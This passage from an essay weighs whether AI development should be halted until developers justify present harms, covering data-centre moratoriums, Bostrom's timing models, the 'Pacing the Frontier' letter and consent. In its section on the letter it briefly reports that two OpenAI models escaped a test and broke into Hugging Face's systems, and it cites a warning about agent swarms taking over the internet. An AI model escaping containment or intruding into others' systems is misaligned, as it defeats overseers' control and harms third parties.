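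Measurements of chatbots' accuracy are also mixed. Answers about news improved in the BBC's tests, but NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims more often once they stopped declining to answer. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had made things up in 33% of its answers in a test about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. The company said this was because o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct ones as well as more false ones. In August, it reported that answers from GPT-5 with web search were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's.

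Accuracy seems to be improving overall, though not with every model. But the number of wrong answers also depends on how many questions people ask. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a reduction of about 27%. The share of people who get news from chatbots each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, an increase of about 43%. If the number of questions per person stayed the same, the public would receive about as many faulty answers as before.

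Cyberattacks are a clearer case of newer models making a harm worse. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Not all of these breaches involved AI, but many probably did.

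A halt in December 2026 would not undo this, because many of the attackers use cheap models that anyone can download. A halt a year or two earlier might have left them with weaker tools, so a halt now could still spare some people from attacks in 2028. However, the British agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Companies can adopt that practice whether or not developers stop training models.

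Developers often have to retrain a model to fix it, so the claim that new models remedy existing harms is a strong objection to banning all training, but a weaker one to limiting capability. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so developers could have kept training less powerful models to reduce their mistakes.

### Moratoriums on data centres

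Opposition to data centres has produced the most direct attempts to block the growth of AI because of present harm. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) gives a University of Virginia research group's count of more than 300 local moratoriums in force in 45 states in early November. They usually last one year, and local governments often say they need the time to write rules on zoning, water and energy. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) gives a higher figure that includes outright bans.

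Voters favoured tighter control of data centres in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided in 2026 by the day after the November midterm elections, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Six days after the elections, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium to the end of June 2027.

In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a data-centre moratorium, three months after Maine's governor vetoed one. Governor Kathy Hochul's order suspends certain environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, while the state studies their effects on electricity, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. She described it as a pause of up to a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline.

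Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reports that the New York legislature had already passed a stricter bill, which was on its way to the governor in December. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the bill covers much smaller data centres and would require a public hearing on each project. Residents would first receive details of the project's electricity and water use and its public subsidies. The developer would have to explain the project to neighbours before building, but would not have to show that the burden on them was permissible.

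The table compares the main measures. Its descriptions of the Texas and Oregon measures come from *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) and date from the start of November.

| Measure | What it stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical local moratorium | Local approval of new data centres | A fixed term, most often one year |
| New York order | Certain state environmental permits | Completion of the state's impact study |
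| Texas freeze | Permits from the state environmental regulator | A decision to resume, after reviews of the grid and water use |
| Oregon freeze | Use of state land; air and water-discharge permits | 1 July 2027 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (proposed) | Building or upgrading AI data centres nationwide | New federal laws, one of which expressly ends the halt |

*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that dislike of AI products motivates some local activists but is almost entirely absent from state bills. No company could get any of these measures lifted by making its chatbot more accurate or compensating a deepfake victim. Of the 473 data-centre bills in the 2026 sessions of Congress and the state legislatures, about 420 dealt with problems that data centres cause or at least showed less enthusiasm for the centres. By the end of July, 47 bills had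 passed, none in Congress, and 16 imposed new regulations.

The federal moratorium bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is the exception. The Office of Bernie Sanders called the halt in data centre construction a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would keep the halt in place until AI products needed federal approval before release, policies were in place to prevent AI from displacing workers, and communities could reject a data centre. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

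Yet the bill's findings are largely predictions by technology executives, such as that half of all entry-level office jobs will be lost. They do not mention anyone AI has already harmed. The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

### How much have the moratoriums stopped?

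Local moratoriums on data centres have stopped very little so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data-centre construction, checked each project inside the moratorium areas. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that, outside the Texas freeze, the firm found only three projects likely to be late. Those three account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in those areas, where a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Most moratoriums did not cover the project's site, affected a permit it did not need, or would expire before they mattered. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027.

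*The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that New York's order has delayed nearly one gigawatt of capacity. But the state is a small market. New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

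The effect could be larger in 2028, because developers have not started building most of what they plan to open that year. Texas accounts for close to 30% of it. Barkin and colleagues calculated that the Texas freeze would delay permits for almost a year if it lasted until new state rules took effect in late summer 2027.

A moratorium can still achieve its local aim. If a town keeps out a data centre, its residents avoid the noise, even if the developer builds in the next county and trains the same model there. But the harm has then moved to other people, which is a reason to set statewide standards and not to judge the policy by its effect on one town. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, by Turner Lee and West, reaches the conclusion stated in its title, which is plainly correct for harms that come from AI products.

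### Growth as leverage

Someone could accept that halting training would not itself reduce a harm and still want regulators to threaten a halt. Suppose a company's image generator can undress people in photographs. A reliable check to prevent this would cost $50 million, while lawsuits from victims cost the company only $5 million. If its next model will earn $200 million a month, and a regulator blocks that model until the check works, the company will install the check as fast as it can, even if the next model has nothing to do with images.

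This argument is good when the company can meet the condition itself and believes the regulator will then let it grow. Both were true of the limits on Wells Fargo and Boeing, but neither is true of the federal data-centre bill, because only Congress could end the halt. The bill therefore gives companies a strong reason to lobby Congress and very little reason to repair anything.

Leverage also secures only what the condition requires. Data-centre developers have begun to offer credits towards household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have started to drop the secrecy agreements they used to make with local officials. These are real concessions, although Barkin and colleagues expected developers to pay for the infrastructure they need anyway. Nobody has offered to help people who were wrongly arrested in order to get a building permit, because no permit depends on it.

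A large threat can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Developers now have to report some serious incidents to regulators in California and the European Union. If every report could freeze a $200-million-a-month product, staff would have a strong reason to decide that an incident was not serious. A regulator that wanted to use such a threat would need to have its own inspectors or treat companies that report faults more leniently than those that hide them.

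### Growing while in breach

The case for a halt can also rest on fairness. Suppose a landlord needs a licence for each block of flats she lets, and she has ignored an order to repair the boilers in her first block. The city may refuse to license a second block, even though this would not help the tenants of the first. She should pay for the repairs before she expands, and she has given future tenants no reason to trust her. On this view, a developer that owes people a justification and won't give one should not be allowed to grow, even if its growth would not make them worse off.

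Harm alone is not enough for the argument, because the landlord has also broken a duty and the city has told her so. A developer that has harmed someone may have a good justification that nobody has yet asked for. It seems fair to restrict the developer only after it has had a reasonable time to answer and has either refused or given an answer that an independent body rejected. The argument may not apply to job losses, since Mill would say that a developer who competes honestly has broken no duty to the workers it displaces.

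The growth must also be related to the breach. The city would not stop the landlord from opening a bakery. Similarly, unanswered complaints about a company's image generator are a poor reason to stop the company from training a weather model. A defender of a broader limit could argue that the same careless managers run both projects. That is sometimes true, and it was roughly the Federal Reserve's reason for limiting the growth of Wells Fargo as a whole, but a regulator would need evidence of it.

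Halting the whole industry weakens the arguments from both leverage and fairness. If one company's product makes 90% of all sexual deepfakes, a general halt punishes several developers that caused little or none of the harm. It also puts less pressure on companies to prevent harm, because they gain nothing by being careful.

Governments sometimes restrict harmless products along with harmful ones. In November 2018, American health officials told people not to eat any romaine lettuce because some of it was making people ill and nobody knew which farms it came from. Growers with clean fields lost sales too, but the warning was reasonable because there was not yet a way to tell safe lettuce from unsafe. Within a week, officials had traced the outbreak to part of California, and growers elsewhere could sell again if they labelled where their lettuce came from.

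AI developers are rarely in that position. An investigator can usually find out which company runs a popular image generator, and a grid operator can identify which data centre needs a new power line. Where several developers have done the same thing, such as training on pirated books, each can be restricted for its own breach. Leverage and fairness therefore both support restricting particular companies and giving each a way to have the restrictions lifted. Neither supports an industry-wide halt unless the source of a serious harm can't be traced. A regulator would also have to stop a company from escaping its record by moving its research into a new subsidiary.

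### Turning lost jobs into a ban

A more ruthless strategy treats present harm as useful. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, proposes using workers' anger over automation to win a long-lasting international ban on advanced AI research. The aim is to prevent human extinction, with job protection as a means to that end. The two philosophers offer this as an alternative to a strategy considered in *AI Survival Stories*, which is to let AI accidents happen to serve as warnings. They object that a small accident can look like a fixable glitch, that a large one may come too late, and that there may be no warning at all.

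Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss, and unions already know how to organise across borders. But Sterri and Skjelbred think the shock has to be fast. If jobs disappear slowly, governments can calm discontent with small concessions, and people may blame themselves for not learning new skills. They write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," and therefore suggest that campaigners might support faster automation in the short run and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections and a basic income.

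They raise the objection that it may be wrong to cause or allow serious harm now to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen. They also raise the objection that high unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, increase the risk of war, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They reply that nobody could build a coalition to slow automation before workers felt threatened. A ban on deployment alone would let research continue, and the models released when the ban ended would be more dangerous and destroy jobs more suddenly.

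As for the harm to workers, they call the strategy "ethically dubious" but note that society normally allows firms to replace workers with machines, largely because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run. This defence does not work, because the strategy's success would undermine it. A clerk who loses her job to a machine may have to accept it because cheaper services will eventually benefit people like her. Under this strategy, campaigners would speed up her dismissal to stop the technology before many of those benefits arrived.

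The strategy also uses her suffering as a means, which is worse under the doctrine of double effect than causing it as a side effect. Opposing her basic income is even harder to defend, because that isn't automation. The campaigners could also hardly tell her what they were doing. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some activists would speed up automation while others organised its victims, and they admit that the plan might defeat itself if it became public. A policy that works only if its victims don't know about it can hardly be justified to them.

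Campaigners may not need to make anyone poorer to win support for a halt. Voters restricted data centres because of harms that developers had already caused or proposed. In November, two leaders of Food & Water Watch, a group known for opposing data centres, called for a brake on the technology itself in *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026). A union could likewise demand both wage insurance for its members and a halt to AI training. Sterri and Skjelbred would warn that the union might win the insurance and then lose interest in the halt. That is quite possible, but its members would have received some of what they were owed.

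## What would waiting cost, and can anyone wait alone?

A halt in AI development would also hurt people. If software that finds tumours arrives two years late, some patients will die of cancers it would have caught in time. Defenders of further development can use the same argument and ask whoever imposes the delay to justify it to those patients.

A developer that chooses to wait can fairly answer that failing to help people needs less justification than injuring them. That answer is poor when a government forbids a willing developer to help a willing patient, because this is more like blocking an ambulance than declining to drive one. A government may block an ambulance that is about to run people over, but it has to take the patient into account.

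Someone who makes the justification argument can't dismiss the patients a delay would kill just because nobody can name them. If developers owe a justification to everyone their products put at risk, including people nobody can identify, then a government that halts development owes one to everyone the halt puts at risk.

### Benefits that researchers have measured

Much of the case against delay relies on forecasts, but researchers have measured some benefits. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 338 cancers, while those who worked without it found 262 in a group of the same size. Using AI also reduced radiologists' readings by 44%. According to results published in January 2026, 82 women in the AI group developed cancers between screenings, compared with 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

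A 2025 study, which OpenAI helped run, covered nearly 40,000 visits to Kenyan clinics. An OpenAI model checked some clinicians' decisions as they worked. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the model, but their patients did not report clearly better recoveries.

A World Bank trial published the same year found that six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot raised Nigerian pupils' test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the added teaching time. Researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo estimated that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same 57 million miles.

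All these benefits come from systems that already exist. If a government banned the training of new models, Swedish radiologists could keep their software and police could keep their cameras. The studies are good evidence against withdrawing useful products, but weaker evidence about what would be lost by halting further development, which depends on how much good improved models would add.

Mathematics offers some of the clearest evidence that newer models can do things older ones could not. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. But a mathematical proof does not itself treat disease, and estimates of how many lives such models will save are still forecasts.

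### Lost or only postponed?

Suppose a new medical model would save 500 dying patients a year and give each of them another 30 years, or 15,000 years of life in total. Its mistakes would also kill 200 people a year, who would lose 30 years each, or 6,000 in total. A one-year delay would then mean a net loss of 9,000 years of life.

Suppose instead that the model would cure 5,000 people of a painful but nonfatal illness. If it came a year late, all 5,000 would still recover, but each would spend another year in pain. If a year in pain is worth half a year in good health, they would lose the equivalent of 2,500 healthy years. The delay would still prevent the loss of 6,000 healthy years, so it would do more good than harm.

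| Effect of a one-year delay, in healthy years of life | Fatal illness | Painful illness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefits forgone | −15,000 | −2,500 |
| Harms avoided | +6,000 | +6,000 |
| Net effect | −9,000 | +3,500 |

It is easy to overstate the harm of a delay by counting postponed benefits as lost. If the patients in pain had 30 years left to live, treating their cures as lost rather than delayed would raise the estimated loss from 2,500 healthy years to 75,000. A patient who dies waiting does lose every benefit she would have had from the model, but a mathematician who waits a year for a proof still gets it.

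A delay could be worthwhile even for the fatal illness if the developer used the time well. If a year of extra work halved the number of fatal mistakes, it would save 3,000 years of life in every later year, and three years of use would make up for the years of life lost by waiting. But this supports delay only if the developer could not have made the same improvement while the model was in use.

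The totals also leave out who bears the harm. If the 200 victims were among the patients, the model would be like Frick's riskier vaccine, and it would be hard to justify the delay to any patient. If the victims were bystanders, like the tenants in the boiler example, they could object to the model even though the totals were the same.

### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the best-known estimates of what we would lose by delaying, and they support opposite conclusions. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he cautiously estimated that about a hundred trillion potential human lives are lost for every second we delay settling the thousands of galaxies around our own. This assumes that a happy life that never begins is a loss, which many philosophers deny.

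But he did not conclude that humanity should hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, who would not survive a very long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all these deaths, tens of millions more people would die if it arrived a year later. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

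His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could reverse ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

On these assumptions, people alive today should accept any risk below about 97% if the only alternative is never to launch. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would fall to about 33%.

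Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe falls faster than people die. In the basic version of this model, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ − *m*₁)⁻¹(*m*₀ + *r*)],

where *p* is the risk of extinction if the launch happens now, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table shows some results.

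| Risk of extinction now | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is very fast, most of the work is soon done and a long delay is unnecessary.

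Bostrom also thinks a pause would achieve most once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet released it, because researchers could then test that system itself. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Halting now until developers had justified present harms would mean pausing at what he considers a worse time. He warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more.

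Using the paper to answer the justification argument raises two problems. Bostrom weighs the risk of extinction against ordinary deaths and leaves out harms such as wrongful arrests and sexual deepfakes. He also averages over people who want different things. A ten-year delay could take away an 80-year-old's only chance of a longer life, but a healthy 20-year-old would probably still be alive at the end of it. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. But a launch would put everyone at risk, and people who would rather wait could not refuse it as a patient can refuse surgery.

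The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the support for faster development in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy, because it leaves out future generations and because a badly run pause could backfire. Some readers have drawn a firmer conclusion. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the argument in *Import AI 445* as "so we should go for it".

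### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Even a developer that thought a delay worthwhile might not want to wait alone. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about this problem, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. A first-day copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and by September there were more than 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

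Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a rough count suggesting that nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by the first evening, as had about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. The signers are a small minority of employees but include many of the most senior researchers.

The letter asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown would require, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

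The signatories worried that if AI research is automated and AI systems start designing their own successors, the systems' abilities could grow faster than people can understand or control. The letter does not mention misinformation, lost jobs or surveillance. Harm that had already happened did add to the alarm. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the signatories did not ask OpenAI to account to Hugging Face for the break-in before training more models.

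The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes three common objections. China might not slow down, established companies might use safety rules to keep out competitors, and the signatories could stop on their own. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." His criticism is a little unfair to the engineers, who can't stop a company by signing a letter, but it is a reasonable challenge to Amodei.

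### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to stop alone if necessary. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models became too dangerous, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its post about the new policy added that tests for dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, that politics in Washington had become more hostile to regulation,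 and that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, where an unconditional promise to stop would have been hardest to keep and might have mattered most.

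If Anthropic defends a decision by pointing out that other companies' models are dangerous too, its policy requires it to publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to get governments to act. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. This is better than only blaming rivals. But the policy covers catastrophic risks, so Anthropic could follow it fully without giving any reasons to someone Claude has already harmed.

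### Is it legal to slow down together?

If no company wants to stop alone, the obvious solution is to agree to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to do so. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day.

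Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four want to represent all paying subscribers to the services in the United States. They are arguing in court that delay is itself a harm, though the harm they describe is a worse chatbot rather than a late cure.

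Public agreement among four leaders is weak evidence of a binding deal, since companies can share an opinion without promising one another anything. An actual agreement on the pace of training would be legally riskier. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that competition would make buildings less safe, but the Court held that judges could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition was dangerous.

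Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting the work. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking for an exemption or for regulation. Either request would leave the decision to a government, which can also require companies to slow down without an agreement between them.

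### If we stop, will others continue?

Companies often describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma, as does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In that situation, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all slowed down. But if executives really believe that racing could kill everyone, a company might prefer to wait as long as it could be sure its rivals were waiting too. It would then need a way to check on them more than a way to punish them. The July letter makes more sense on this second view, because it asked for the tools that would make a slowdown possible.

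Short pauses are possible without any agreement. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its training. The company still released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, in early September, and had already started training a stronger one. So OpenAI could wait briefly without losing its place near the front, though this does not show that it could wait a year.

Rivals limit what a longer pause can achieve. Suppose the developer of the boiler chatbot withdraws it and all the users switch to a competitor. If the competitor's advice is equally dangerous, 20 tenants a year will still suffer brain damage. A competitor that is twice as careful would harm 10 a year, and a less careful one could harm 30. Stopping achieves nothing only if rivals would cause the same harm just as soon and the company's decision would not lead a rival or a government to act differently.

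These conditions rarely hold exactly among the leading AI companies. Bostrom thinks the front-runner is a few months ahead, so if it stopped, the next dangerous capability might arrive a few months later, which is a small effect but not zero. The usual objection is that China would catch up. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a serious objection to a long American halt, but a weaker one to a short pause or to an agreement that China had also signed.

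### Why "someone else would do it" may not be enough

Many philosophers think it can be wrong to take part in something harmful even when stopping would achieve nothing. Derek Parfit imagined two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman made any difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody wronged him. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

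Each AI company can truthfully say that the others will continue even if it waits, but the others will continue partly because they are saying the same thing. If this excused one company, it would excuse all of them, and none would owe anything to the people their systems have harmed.

Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who needs a job and is offered one developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take his place. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do.

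William MacAskill gives replaceability more weight. He has argued that it can make a morally controversial career easier to defend, for example if someone takes a highly paid job that another person would have taken anyway and gives much of the salary to charity. This is plausible when the replacement would do at least as much harm and less good. But even if taking the job has good results, the person harmed may still ask why this person was entitled to harm her, just as someone who has been burgled may ask this of a burglar who says another would have done it anyway.

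Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, asked his colleagues whether they should carry on because "it's happening anyway". Anyone who answers yes should at least be trying to change the conditions that keep it happening. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of weakening or opposing proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI was helping to maintain the lack of rules that it gives as a reason for not stopping.

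### A careful company at the front

A better reply from developers is that a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than by leaving. It can study the most capable models, show rivals that safeguards are affordable, and speak to governments with more authority. Coxon said Anthropic's staff saw their work this way and believed they had to get there first because no rival would be as responsible.

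There is some evidence for this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. Anthropic's refusal to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance shows that it matters which company holds a contract. But the other companies might have written safety frameworks anyway, and a careful company also adds to the competition that pushes its rivals to move faster.

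Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe if the careful company stays out. If it joins and takes the lead, others copy its safeguards and the chance falls to 8%. If it joins without taking the lead, it makes the others hurry and the chance rises to 12%. The company should then join only if it is more likely than not to take the lead. Most founders probably believe this of their own company, but only one company can lead, so most of them must be wrong.

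The argument also weakens as competition makes the company less careful. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which is a reason for doubt, though the company would say that keeping the promise could have let developers who never made one take the lead. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, said that he believed the company was trying its best but that it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

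Even if the argument succeeds, it mainly defends continuing to compete. It does little to defend harms that a company could prevent or compensate for without falling behind. A company that fears falling a year behind its rivals has a reason to keep training, but it can usually pay an injured tenant, or fix an image generator that undresses people, and still train its next model.

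## Who has the authority to accept a justification?

Suppose the boiler chatbot's developer writes to the 20 injured tenants, explaining the chatbot's benefits, describing the filter it has installed and offering each of them $5 million. Nineteen accept, but one says that no amount of saved paperwork could excuse what happened to her. Somebody has to decide whether the developer may expand, and the third premise of the justification argument doesn't specify who.

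Whether a justification is sound doesn't depend on whether anyone accepts it, but a rule that stops an activity until someone has justified it needs a person or body whose acceptance counts. The main candidates are the people harmed, the product's users, regulators or courts, and the public.

### The people harmed

The tenants have the strongest claim to decide, because the complaint is theirs. Agreement can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of borrowing, which would be stealing without the owner's agreement. It is too late for a tenant to consent to an injury she has already suffered, but she can give up her complaint about it.

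A person harmed by AI can accept a justification only for herself. When Robert Williams settled with Detroit over his wrongful arrest, he ended only his own lawsuit. A tenant who has died can't accept a justification, and neither can a graduate who doesn't know she missed out on a job because of AI. A tenant with medical bills may sign a settlement because she needs the money, whatever she thinks of the justification.

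Some people will reject even a good justification. A burglar caught by a face-recognition camera is unlikely to agree that the police were right to scan him. Contractualists therefore ask what a person could reasonably reject, but someone still has to judge what is reasonable, and it should not be the developer.

### Does using a chatbot count as consent?

Philosophers have long faced a similar problem in explaining why governments may rule people who never agreed to be ruled. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) applies the philosophers' answers to AI and distinguishes three kinds of consent.

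- Actual consent, which they call explicit, is a deliberate agreement, such as signing a form before an operation.
- Tacit consent is agreement that we infer from what someone does. John Locke thought that a traveller who used a country's roads had tacitly agreed to obey its laws while she was there.
- Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls asked what principles we would choose if we did not know whether we would be rich or poor.

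Using a chatbot is at most tacit consent, and only to risks that fall on the user. It implies even that much only if she knows roughly what she is accepting and could refuse without losing much. Someone who asks a chatbot for jokes can easily stop, but a clerk whose employer requires her to use one can't easily refuse, and neither can a claimant whose benefits depend on a program's assessment.

Many people don't know when they are using AI. In February, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Sixty percent said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they ever had.

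Heavy use does not imply approval either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July. Among those who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 63% said the government had done too little to regulate it, while 29% expected it to have a positive effect on the country and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used AI that month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. A developer that consulted only its users would therefore get a much more positive response than one that consulted everybody. It would also leave out the tenants, and users cannot consent on the tenants' behalf to carbon monoxide in their flats.

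Hypothetical consent extends to people who never chose to be affected. If a woman did not know whether she would be a user or a tenant, she might well accept the chatbot, provided the developer paid for any injury. But Robert Nozick objected that you don't have permission to do something to people just because they would agree to it. Even if I would gladly have sold you my car for $5,000, you may not drive it away and leave the money on my doorstep. Hypothetical consent is a good test of whether a rule is fair, but it doesn't replace asking people when that is possible.

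Where people can't realistically opt out, Chung and Schiff would replace consent with safeguards. Citizens would get time to examine and challenge a new automated rule before it took effect, a named authority would be legally accountable for the system, and officials could reverse decisions that affected people's rights. These safeguards would help a benefit claimant, but it would be better not to call them consent, since she still could not refuse.

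Chung and Schiff also measured AI governance against the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and found it fell short of all five. For example, Rousseau thought people should make the laws they obey, and few people have any influence over the rules in a benefits program. The agreement among such different theories is striking, but hardly any modern law would meet Rousseau's standard, and Chung and Schiff did not test a particular law or company. Their conclusion also applies better to software that a government imposes on people than to a chatbot they can close.

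### Regulators and courts

Regulators and courts can make decisions that bind everyone, including a tenant who refuses to settle. If a regulator accepts the developer's reasons, the developer knows it may continue and competitors know what they must show.

When an official accepts a justification, that settles what the law allows, but it may not resolve the complaint. American regulators had approved Vioxx, yet in 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from people who had taken it. A graduate whom nobody hired has no claim to take to court. A regulator in Washington also has no duty to consider a tenant in Manila, even if her landlord took advice from a chatbot that is also used in the United States.

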